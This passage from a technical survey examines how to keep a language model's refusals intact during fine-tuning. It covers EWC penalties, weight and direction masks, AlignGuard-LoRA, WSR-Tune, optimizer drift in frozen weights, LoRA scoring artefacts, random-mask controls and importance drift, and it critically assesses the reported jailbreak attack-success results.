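$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

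where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ the parameter's value before fine-tuning, $F_i$ its diagonal Fisher information and $\lambda$ the overall strength of the penalty.

Suppose there is only one parameter, and the new task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}c(\theta-\theta_{\text{new}})^2$. The total is then lowest at a weighted average of the old value and the value that suits the new task:

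$$\theta = \frac{c\,\theta_{\text{new}} + \lambda F\,\theta^*}{c + \lambda F}.$$

The parameter moves 90% of the way to its new optimum if $\lambda F$ is a ninth of $c$, and 10% of the way if $\lambda F$ is nine times $c$. Freezing the parameter is equivalent to making $\lambda F$ infinite, so a mask acts as a penalty with only two settings, zero and infinity.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. Let $D_{\text{old}}$ be the data from which the model learned the old behaviour and $D_{\text{new}}$ the fine-tuning data. If the two are independent,

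$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) - \log p(D_{\text{new}}).$$

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on $\theta$. All the information from the old data is in the middle term, so a developer who knew that term exactly could discard the old examples. Nobody can compute it for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian distribution centred on $\theta^*$, in which each parameter's precision (the inverse of its variance) is its Fisher information. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the penalty is too. A parameter with a hundred times the Fisher information of another has a tenth of the standard deviation, so it can move only a tenth as far for the same penalty.

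The derivation also implies a value for $\lambda$. If $F_i$ and the new loss are both averages over examples, $\lambda$ should equal the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. But a company that downloads a chat model doesn't know how many examples were used to train it to refuse. If the company counted its 128 calibration examples as the old ones and had 5,000 new ones, it would get $\lambda = 0.026$, as if the model had learned to refuse from those 128 examples alone. In practice developers choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did for their Atari experiments, and each trial requires a training run.

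In those experiments a single network played ten games in turn. Without the penalty it never learned more than one, and its total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game. With the penalty it learned several. Each game also had a few parameters of its own in every layer and a separate memory of recent play, which helped the network and which a fine-tuned chat model would lack.

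EWC stores two extra numbers per parameter, the old value and the score. For a model with eight billion parameters, these take up 32 GB at 16-bit precision, twice the size of the model. How much EWC limits learning depends on $\lambda$ and on how far the high-scoring parameters would have to move for the new task.

A single $\lambda$ for the whole network may suit some parts better than others. In *AIM*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. The layers that pass visual information to the rest of the model have about a hundredth as many parameters as the text layers, but higher average Fisher information ($1.68 \times 10^{-9}$ against $0.98 \times 10^{-9}$). They argue that EWC neglects these layers because the text layers contribute most of the terms in the penalty. This is doubtful because the pull on a parameter depends only on its own score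 and displacement, however many other terms there are.

This problem matters more for masks. In the same model, the layers that combine pictures and text had an average Fisher information of $28.3 \times 10^{-9}$. A single cut-off for the whole network would probably freeze mostly those layers and leave the small visual layers trainable. AIM therefore uses a mask with a separate cut-off for each part of the model.

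### Masks that give each task its own weights

Some methods from continual learning guarantee that an old task's performance will not change at all. PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, introduced for image classifiers, does this in four steps:

1. Train the network on the first task, then set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero.
2. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them for good.
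3. Train the zeroed weights on the second task. The frozen weights still take part in the computation but do not change.
4. Prune the second task's weights in the same way, and use the ones this frees for a third task.

At test time the user says which task an image belongs to, and the network switches off every weight added after that task, so it computes exactly what it computed when it learned the task.

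Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and added three tasks: recognising bird species, car models and kinds of flowers. The table gives error rates.

| | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 28.42% | 22.57% | 13.97% | 8.65% |
| PackNet, 75% pruned after ImageNet | 30.87% | 24.95% | 15.75% | 9.75% |
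| PackNet, 50% pruned after ImageNet | 29.33% | 25.72% | 18.08% | 10.09% |
| Only a new output layer trained | 28.42% | 36.76% | 56.42% | 20.50% |

Performance on the old task drops only once, when pruning frees weights for new tasks, and the new tasks do better when more weights are freed. The free weights eventually run out. If every round prunes 75% of the weights still free, 75% of all weights are free after one task, 56% after two and 42% after three. A mask for two tasks needs only one bit per weight, or 1 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model. Training took about 1.5 times as long as simple fine-tuning.

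Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, proposed a method called HAT, which masks units (neurons, or the filters of an image network) and learns the mask by gradient descent while it learns the task. Each unit $i$ has a gate $a_i = \sigma(s\,e_i)$, where $e_i$ is a trainable number, $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, and $s$ is a scale that grows during each pass through the data until the gate is almost fully open or shut. The network multiplies the unit's output by its gate. When the next task arrives, HAT scales the gradient of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$:

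$$g'_{ij} = \left[1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\right] g_{ij}.$$

In HAT, a weight cannot change if the gates on both units it connects were open for an earlier task, but it can change freely if either gate was shut. With gates of 0.9 and 0.6, it changes at 40% of the normal rate. An extra term in the loss penalises each task for using new units, but not for reusing old ones, so that some units remain for later tasks. On sequences of eight image datasets, HAT reduced forgetting by 45% to 80% compared with the best competing methods. It stores one number per unit and task, far fewer than a mask over weights requires.

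Neither guarantee holds for a chat model. Under HAT, a weight from a shut unit to an open one can change freely, because the old task's gate multiplies the shut unit's output by zero. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) also notes that units with a gate of zero can change without affecting the old task's output. But this works only if the network restores the old gates whenever it performs the old task. PackNet likewise has to switch off the newer weights when it performs the old task.

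A company's billing assistant has to refuse harmful requests while its new weights are active, because those weights contain what it has learned about billing. Switching them off for suspicious requests would restore the old refusals exactly, but the company would need a separate system to recognise such requests, and the assistant would use the wrong weights whenever that system made a mistake. Without the switch, training can still change the signals that reach the frozen weights, which is the weakness described earlier.

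### Freezing neurons and layers

Masks that cover whole neurons or layers are simpler than masks over individual weights. RSN-Tune freezes individual neurons that matter to refusals, so its mask needs one bit per neuron. SPPFT, proposed by Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and others, freezes middle layers and needs only one bit per layer. Freezing whole layers also saves memory during training. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every trainable parameter, which take up 64 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model at 32-bit precision, and a frozen layer needs neither. Freezing scattered weights usually saves no memory, because standard software stores the averages for a whole weight matrix at a time.

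A coarse mask uses up capacity faster. If a tenth of a neuron's weights matter to refusals, freezing the neuron also freezes the other nine tenths, while leaving it trainable lets fine-tuning change the tenth that matters. When Mallya and Lazebnik tried removing entire filters from their image networks instead of single weights, they could not remove enough to fit several tasks without a significant loss of accuracy.

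In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) compare freezing neurons with freezing individual weights as ways to preserve refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured the average attack success rate over plain harmful prompts and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts rewritten to get past a model's refusals). The rate was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 15.8% with safety-critical neurons frozen, and 9.2% with individual weights frozen. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was almost the same in the two runs with freezing (40.3% and 40.4%). Those runs also used different methods to choose what to freeze, so the finer mask may not explain all of the difference in attack success.

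### Directions instead of single weights

Even a mask over single weights ignores the interactions between them, which a limit on directions can take into account. Suppose the loss on the protected behaviour has the curvature matrix

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A change $d$ to the two weights then raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$. Both weights have the same diagonal score, 10, so the scores give no reason to freeze one and not the other. If we freeze the second, a step of length 1 in the first raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 5$.

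The eigenvectors of $H$ are $(1,1)$, with curvature 19, and $(1,-1)$, with curvature 1. If we freeze the direction $(1,1)$, the weights can move only by equal and opposite amounts, and a step of length 1 does $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.5$ of damage. Freezing a single weight also leaves one direction free for learning, but a step of the same length then does ten times as much damage. More generally, if a developer freezes $k$ directions, choosing the $k$ steepest gives the smallest worst-case damage for a step of a given length, as far as the quadratic approximation holds.

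EWC with diagonal scores has a related problem. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives a penalty of 5 for a unit step along either eigenvector, when the correct penalties are 9.5 and 0.5. It therefore underprotects the dangerous direction and needlessly restricts movement along the harmless one.

Such correlations arise easily. For example, a neuron might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results. If the inputs nearly always rise and fall together, raising both weights changes the neuron's output a lot, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes it, because the effects cancel.

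The drawback is storage, because a direction through the whole parameter space has as many components as the model has parameters. A thousand directions for an eight-billion-parameter model would take 16 TB at 16-bit precision. Practical methods therefore look for directions within one layer at a time and ignore correlations between layers.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

LoRA leaves the stored weights unchanged, so masking them has no effect. The trained addition $\Delta W = AB$ can still change every entry of the combined weight matrix, and freezing an entry of $A$ or $B$ does not fix any particular entry of their product. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) places its limit on the product itself.

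They first compute gradients $\nabla L$ of the new task's loss for each layer on a few hundred examples and form the empirical Fisher matrix $F = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top]$. They keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, enough to account for about 80% of the total, as the columns of a matrix $U_m$. The projection $P = U_m U_m^\top$ then splits the update in two:

$$\Delta W = \underbrace{P\,\Delta W}_{\text{sensitive part}} + \underbrace{(I-P)\,\Delta W}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

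Training adds the penalty $\lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2} P\,\Delta W\rVert^2$ on the sensitive part of the update. The penalty for a given movement is nine times as large in a direction with eigenvalue 9 as in one with eigenvalue 1. A milder penalty stabilises the rest of the update, and two further terms are meant to keep the parts from overlapping.

Das and colleagues tested AlignGuard-LoRA on DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. The original Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. It refused 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training on summarisation and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. AlignGuard-LoRA's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was less than 0.4 points below that of ordinary LoRA. Das and colleagues report that the method added less than 15% to training time.

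If those figures are right, the method prevented the whole loss, but Das and colleagues describe the same result as a 50% reduction in drift. They also report that removing one of the overlap terms increased drift by 11.4%. That term measures the angle between the two parts of the update, which are always at right angles because $P(I-P)=0$, so the term is always zero and cannot affect training. Either the code differs from the published equations or the differences between runs are mostly noise. They tested only one model, which they describe as Llama 3 with seven billion parameters, a size Meta did not release.

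The choice of data for the Fisher matrix matters more for interpreting the result. The matrix comes from the new task's loss, not from examples of refusing, so the penalty falls on the directions to which the new task is most sensitive. Das and colleagues defend this choice by showing that moving along the high-scoring directions also reduced refusals most, though they measured that on DriftCheck too. The penalty may simply slow fine-tuning as a whole. A useful comparison would be ordinary LoRA with a lower learning rate, adjusted to reach the same GLUE score.

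### WSR-Tune

Kim and colleagues choose their directions using examples of the protected behaviour. Their method, WSR-Tune, describes the weights in new coordinates and then applies an ordinary mask. In the two-weight example, the new coordinates would be $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. The curvature matrix becomes diagonal, with entries 19 and 1, and freezing the first coordinate freezes the steep direction.

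For a real layer with weight matrix $W$, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and record the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, which are the patterns in which the inputs vary together, and make them the columns of $U$.
3. Rewrite the weights as $\widetilde W = WU$. Each entry of $\widetilde W$ is now a combination of one neuron's weights.
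4. Score each entry by the size of the refusal loss's gradient with respect to it, summed over the calibration data, and freeze the top 10% in each layer.
5. Fine-tune the other entries, then convert back with $W = \widetilde W U^\top$.

The rotation uses the correlations among a layer's inputs, which determine how much a change in the weights will alter the layer's output. It doesn't measure whether that output matters to refusing, so the gradient scores are still needed. Freezing entries after the rotation constrains almost every original weight without fixing its value. With 10% of entries frozen, 98.2% of the original weights could still change, but only in combination with others.

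Finding the new coordinates for Llama-2-7B-Chat took 9.5 minutes on one GPU, compared with 39 minutes for training. The matrices $U$ contain about five billion numbers, roughly three quarters of the model's parameter count, but they can be discarded after training.

Kim and colleagues' most striking comparison uses a Llama-2-7B model that had been through safety training:

| Frozen during fine-tuning | Average attack success |
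|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84% |
| 10% of ordinary weights | 33.95% |
| 30% of ordinary weights | 21.44% |
| 50% of ordinary weights | 18.43% |
| 10% after rotation | 14.67% |

Freezing a tenth of the rotated coordinates preserved safety better than freezing half the ordinary weights. But Kim and colleagues don't report task accuracy for these runs, and a model usually keeps more of its safety when it learns less from fine-tuning. For example, two rival methods in their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat limited attack success to 5–6%, but scored only about 20% on the mathematics problems, half the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

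They do report accuracy in a separate set of runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the benefit of rotation is much smaller:

| Frozen during fine-tuning | Average attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| High-scoring ordinary weights | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| 1% after rotation | 6.82% | 38.82% |
| 10% after rotation | 6.90% | 38.99% |
| 30% after rotation | 8.07% | 40.41% |
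| 50% after rotation | 5.06% | 37.76% |
| 10% after rotation, outputs relabelled | 8.38% | 39.95% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing high-scoring weights. Rotation lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4. With 30% frozen, the rotated version had the same accuracy as the unrotated one, and its attack success was only 1.1 points lower.

A difference that small could be chance. Kim and colleagues used only one random seed, but the last row of the table happens to provide an estimate of the noise. In that run, they shuffled the order of each layer's outputs and flipped some of their signs. This only relabels the coordinates, so in exact arithmetic the results would have matched the ordinary 10% run, but attack success differed by 1.5 points and accuracy by 1.0.

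The experiments also lack two controls. Kim and colleagues did not freeze a random 10% of the weights, which would show how much of the benefit depends on the scores. They also did not rotate the weights and then train with nothing frozen. Their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate, so rotation changes training even without a mask. Freezing 1% worked as well as freezing 10%, which would be expected if rotation packs the relevant information into very few coordinates, as they propose, or if the rotation itself caused much of the effect.

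They checked whether the mask is specific to safety. The frozen directions accounted for 53% of the squared size of the layers' inputs on harmful prompts not used to build the mask, and 36% on mathematics problems. For the unrotated mask, the figures were 32% and 29%. Rotation makes the mask more selective, but the rotated mask still covers over a third of the activity on mathematics, the new task. This is in line with other evidence that safety and general learning overlap.

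Results on other models depend heavily on what WSR-Tune is compared with. Each cell below gives average attack success, then accuracy on the new task. That task was GSM8K for every model except the two Llama-3 models, which were trained on MATH, a harder mathematics set.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | WSR-Tune | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% / 41.2% | 6.9% / 39.0% | 25.9% / 36.2% |
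| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% / 45.9% | 1.4% / 49.6% | 21.6% / 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% / 21.5% | 6.4% / 22.4% | 8.2% / 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% / 12.1% | 5.6% / 13.7% | 5.8% / 25.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% / 67.3% | 2.7% / 70.8% | 3.1% / 71.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% / 69.8% | 5.0% / 70.8% | 12.9% / 70.7% |

WSR-Tune had lower attack success than ordinary fine-tuning on all six models and higher accuracy on five. The safety gains were large on the two Llama-2 models, and they remained when the responses were judged by a language model instead of by a search for refusal phrases. Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage to the newer models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA with no protection was about as safe as WSR-Tune and nearly twice as accurate.

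Nearly all the successful attacks in these tests were jailbreaks. Even with nothing frozen, the six models answered at most 0.2% of the plain harmful prompts after fine-tuning, so the gains from freezing are almost all in resistance to jailbreaks.

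## Applying the mask in training and comparing it with a random one

The obvious way to freeze a parameter is to set its gradient to zero at every training step. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning language models, the parameter can still move. AdamW updates each parameter $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda_w\theta_t.$$

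Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients (the momentum), $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Masking the gradient keeps new gradients out of $\hat m_t$, but it does not cancel the weight decay or the momentum already stored.

### Frozen parameters that move

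Weight decay multiplies a masked parameter by $1-\eta\lambda_w$ at every step. With an average learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the parameter shrinks by 4% over 8,000 steps.

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe adding 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, then trying to train only the new tokens' rows in the input and output matrices. They masked the old tokens' rows, but these still drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from 79.0% before the run to 34.0% after it, when guessing would give 25%.

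Raj and colleagues blame the drift, but drift may not be the whole explanation. Weight decay shrinks all the masked rows in the same proportion, so it would scale the old tokens' logits by only about 0.96. Another run, which trained the new rows on Indian-language text alone, also reached only 50.0%. Raj and colleagues attribute that to the new tokens taking probability from the old ones, which can happen even when everything else stays fixed. Making a tenth of the training text English brought the score back to 79.0%. Freezing every original parameter perfectly would therefore not have been enough, because the new parameters could lower the score by themselves.

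Stored momentum can keep moving masked parameters when a developer applies a mask partway through training or resumes from a saved optimiser state. At the usual setting, $\hat m_t$ keeps 90% of its value at each step, so a parameter masked mid-run moves a further distance equal to about nine steps ($0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$). *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models through self-play, derives the same drift for runs of steps with zero gradients. A method that recomputes its mask during training would have this problem each time the mask changes.

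The remedy is to mask the final update instead of the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-M)\odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is everything the optimiser wants to add, weight decay included, and $M$ is 1 for frozen parameters and 0 for the rest. Copying the saved values back after each step has the same effect. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) proves that this holds the values fixed whatever the weight decay and whatever momentum the optimiser has inherited. Raj and colleagues adopted it, and they also compare the frozen rows bit for bit with the originals during training.

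Freezing whole layers is easier than freezing scattered weights. PyTorch's optimisers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still take a step when the gradient is zero, according to the documentation for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*. PyTorch stores one gradient for a whole weight matrix, so a mask over scattered weights has to set their gradients to zero. Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune, which blocks the gradients of selected coefficients, needs the same precaution whenever weight decay is on.

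### What a freeze means under LoRA

Under LoRA, a bit-for-bit check of the stored weights always passes, because training never touches them. The model computes with the effective weight $W = W_0 + \alpha BA$, where $W_0$ is the stored matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the trainable factors and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Each entry of the addition is a sum over the rank $r$:

$$(BA)_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

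At rank 16, freezing 15 of the 16 numbers in a row of $B$ still lets every effective weight in the corresponding row of the weight matrix change. Freezing the whole row of $B$ at zero prevents this, but only by fixing all the weights that feed one neuron.

The factors are also poor units to score, because each factor's score depends on the current value of the other. For a single weight $w = w_0 + ba$ with Fisher information $F_w$, the chain rule gives the two factors the scores $F_b = a^2F_w$ and $F_a = b^2F_w$.

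*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining EWC with LoRA on an image classifier that learned 100 classes in ten stages. Final accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 86.4% with a separate penalty on each LoRA factor and 87.9% with a penalty on their product. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the advantage of penalising the product is probably real. Penalising the product used 6 GB of extra memory, compared with 4 GB for separate penalties.

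The starting point of LoRA creates a more basic problem. Standard LoRA sets $A$ to random values and $B$ to zero, so that the model begins unchanged. Let $G_{ij}$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the effective weight $W_{ij}$. By the chain rule, the slope for one entry of $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_{kj}} = \alpha\sum_i B_{ik}\,G_{ij},$$

and while every $B_{ik}$ is still zero, this comes to

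$$\alpha\sum_i 0\cdot G_{ij} = 0.$$

Any gradient-based importance score computed at this point is zero for every entry of $A$, whatever the calibration data. A mask that freezes the highest-scoring entries would therefore freeze only entries of $B$ and leave all of $A$ trainable. But $A$ begins to matter as soon as the first update makes $B$ non-zero.

The pruning scores also fail here. SNIP multiplies each parameter by its gradient, so it gives zero for both factors, because the gradient of $A$ is zero and $B$ itself is zero. Wanda depends on the size of the weights, so it would select only from $A$. A developer can avoid these artefacts by scoring the effective weight, or by using a variant such as PiSSA that starts with both factors non-zero. Scoring after a few hundred training steps would also work, but refusals may already have weakened by then.

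### Why the control has to match

Besides ranking parameters, a mask chosen by importance trains fewer of them than ordinary fine-tuning does, and may concentrate them in one factor or a few layers. Either change could reduce forgetting even if the importance scores were useless. Random masking can itself help. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) reports that skipping randomly chosen blocks of the optimiser's updates has a regularising effect that depends on the curvature of the loss. Comparing a scored mask only with unrestricted training therefore attributes all these effects to the scores.

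The right control is a random mask of the same size drawn from the same parameters. When layers are frozen, the control is to freeze the same number of randomly chosen layers.

In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much the matching matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with rank-16 LoRA on five tasks in sequence: programming, medical questions, legal questions, mathematics and creative writing, with 500 training examples each. Before the first task, they scored the LoRA parameters by average gradient size on 64 Alpaca examples. They trained only the highest-scoring parameters and froze the rest throughout. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on the first four tasks between learning each one and finishing the sequence.

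The first comparison was the conventional one, in which each method selects a tenth of all the LoRA parameters. Forgetting averaged 0.437 with the gradient mask and 0.428 with the random one over five seeds, so the ranking seemed to make no difference. But the gradient mask selected only parameters in $B$, while the random mask selected from both factors.

When both masks left exactly 10% of $B$ (1,651,508 parameters) trainable, the random mask did better with all seven seeds. The table gives averages over the first four tasks.

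| | Random 10% of $B$ | Highest-gradient 10% of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss just after learning each task | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| Loss at the end of the sequence | 1.89 | 1.97 |
| Forgetting | 0.294 | 0.449 |

The gradient mask learned the tasks better, so it started with lower loss on them, but it ended with higher loss. The lower initial loss accounts for nearly half of the difference in forgetting (0.074 of 0.155), and the higher final loss for the rest. The difference in final loss is less certain. The random mask had the lower final loss with six of the seven seeds (p = 0.023), but dropping any one of three particular seeds raises the p-value to just above 0.05.

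The medical task accounts for 80% of the difference in forgetting, and the legal task for almost none. A repeat on Microsoft's Phi-2 gave a similar result with all four seeds, again mostly because of the medical task. Task order matters more than the choice of mask, though. When Sun and colleagues reversed the order with one seed, forgetting fell to about 0.11 for every mask they tried.

Accuracy did not confirm the result. Sun and colleagues could measure it reliably only on the medical and legal tasks, with 100 questions each. The gradient mask retained 0.94 percentage points more accuracy on average than the random mask, with a 95% interval from 2.91 points worse to 4.80 points better. They had decided in advance to call the random mask no worse if the interval ruled out its being 4 points worse, and it did not. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about twenty seeds.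 Loss and accuracy can diverge because loss depends on the probability of the correct answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether that answer is the most probable option.

It is not clear why the random mask led to less forgetting. The gradient mask selected 29% of the available parameters in the attention output matrices but only 4% in one of the feed-forward matrices. This unevenness is probably not the main cause, because spreading the selection evenly over the matrices left forgetting close to the gradient mask's level with three of four seeds. The choice of calibration data also made little difference in the single run that tested it. Scoring parameters on the five tasks themselves replaced about a quarter of those selected, but forgetting changed only from 0.491 to 0.495.

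### What this implies for freezing

Sun and colleagues used scores to choose which parameters to train, rather than which to freeze as a safeguard would. If moving high-gradient parameters causes more forgetting than moving random ones, freezing them might well reduce forgetting, so the result is mildly encouraging. It does not test freezing, however, because the scores came from general instructions rather than the behaviour the mask was supposed to preserve.

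A direct test for refusals would be to freeze the top 10% of parameters by refusal score in one set of runs and a random 10% from the same matrices in another, then compare refusals at equal performance on the new task. The difference may be hard to detect because the two masks would share about 90% of their trainable parameters, whereas the two 10% masks that Sun and colleagues trained shared only about a tenth.

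### Choosing layers by sensitivity

Training the most sensitive parts has given the opposite result at the level of whole layers. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) add LoRA only to the layers most sensitive to the new task. They measure a layer's sensitivity by the average empirical Fisher information of its parameters. To save computation, they estimate the ranking from the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. Layers with lower similarity, which change their input more, tend to have higher Fisher information, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. Computing the similarities for a three-billion-parameter model on 100 examples took 2.8 seconds.

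They fine-tuned four models on mathematics and measured average accuracy on three tests of commonsense reasoning:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA in all layers | EWC with LoRA | Same number of random layers | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 25.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1% | 43.8% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.0% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 34.8% |
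| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 37.0% | 39.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

For any one model, accuracy on mathematics varied by at most 2.3 points between these methods, so the differences in retention are not simply the result of learning less. Training randomly chosen layers isolates the benefit of training fewer layers. This accounted for 12.9 of the 14.3 points gained over ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B, but only 1.5 of the 9.2 on Mistral-7B. Choosing layers by rank rather than at random helped on all four models, though Pang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

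The retention scores also need caution, because some of the differences probably reflect whether a model still answers in the expected format. Guessing would give about 28% on these tests, so the 8B model was barely above chance before fine-tuning and below it after ordinary LoRA. The same model's score rose from 32.0% to 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on programming, which is unlikely to have taught it much common sense.

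These results do not directly contradict those of Sun and colleagues, who scored single parameters on general instructions and measured loss on tasks learned during the experiment, whereas Pang and colleagues scored whole layers on the new task. A layer can be important for mathematics but not for common sense, and training it is then sensible. But their score, like any computed on the new task, could equally select a layer that refusals depend on.

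### Does less movement mean less forgetting?

EWC assumes that moving parameters with high Fisher information harms old tasks. Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, measured this movement directly as

$$E = \sum_i F_i(\Delta\theta_i)^2,$$

which is the EWC penalty without its constant factor. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies each existing weight by a factor close to 1 instead of adding to it, and discourages overlap between the updates for different tasks. They compared it with two earlier LoRA methods on T5-large, a language model from Google, which learned four text-classification tasks in sequence. The table gives the range of $E$ between the last two tasks over three task orders, and the average final accuracy on all the tasks.

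| Method | Fisher-weighted movement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| N-LoRA | about $10^{-10}$ | 78.8% |
| O-LoRA | 0.09 to 0.42 | 75.8% |
| OLieRA | 1.04 to 3.92 | 79.6% |

The method with the most movement had the highest accuracy, and the method with almost none was a close second. Cao and Wu conclude that controlled movement along sensitive directions lets tasks share what the model has learned. This is plausible for tasks as similar as classifying reviews and news articles. A penalty based on Fisher information is the same for a move in either direction, even if one direction would help both tasks.

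The comparison is weaker than it looks. Average accuracy combines how well the model learned each task with how much it retained, and OLieRA's lead over N-LoRA is only 0.8 points. Cao and Wu also do not say whether $\Delta\theta$ is the low-rank product or the resulting change in the weights. OLieRA multiplies the product by the existing weights, most of which are much smaller than 1, so using the product itself would greatly overstate how far the weights moved.

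## Whether scores from the starting point stay valid

A static mask relies on importance scores from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Those scores can change as training moves the parameters, an effect called importance drift. A model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show the problem. Let the loss on the protected behaviour be

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(x + 0.5\,y^2\right)^2.$$

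At the starting point, $x=y=0$, the protected loss is zero. Its curvature is 1 along $x$ and 0 along $y$, so a developer would freeze $x$ and leave $y$ trainable. Suppose the new task then moves $y$ to 2. The protected loss rises to 2 and its curvature along $y$ rises to 6, so $y$, which seemed unimportant at the start, now matters more than $x$. Moving $x$ to −2 would bring the loss back to zero, but training can't do this because $x$ is frozen.

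The scores were exactly right at the starting point, and more calibration data would not have changed them. With $x$ frozen, the protected loss is $y^4/8$. Its slope and curvature are both zero at $y = 0$, so the second-order expansion that justifies freezing omits this term.

### The case that drift is inevitable

Springer and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to damage a protected behaviour even when its first steps do no harm. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss and $\nabla g$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix of the protected behaviour at the starting parameters $\theta^*$, and $P$ the projection onto its $d$ steepest directions. The argument has three conditions:

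1. Nearly all the curvature lies in those $d$ directions. Each has curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvatures of all the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. The new task's gradient initially almost avoids them: $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. The new task's own curvature turns training towards them: $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$.

If training is treated as continuous motion, the parameters move with velocity $-g$. The gradient changes along the way, which gives the path an acceleration of $(\nabla g)\,g$. After time $t$,

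$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The velocity term barely moves the parameters in the steep directions, but the acceleration term does move them there. Weighted by $F^{1/2}$, this movement is at least $\gamma t^2/2$, minus smaller terms. The damage is half the square of the movement, or $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Under this law, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. Springer and colleagues suggest that this fast growth is why refusals can seem intact for a while and then fail abruptly.

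The proof has a gap. It uses a quadratic estimate of the damage, and the estimate's error grows with the cube of the distance moved. That distance is proportional to $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$, which is larger than the $t^4$ term early in training.

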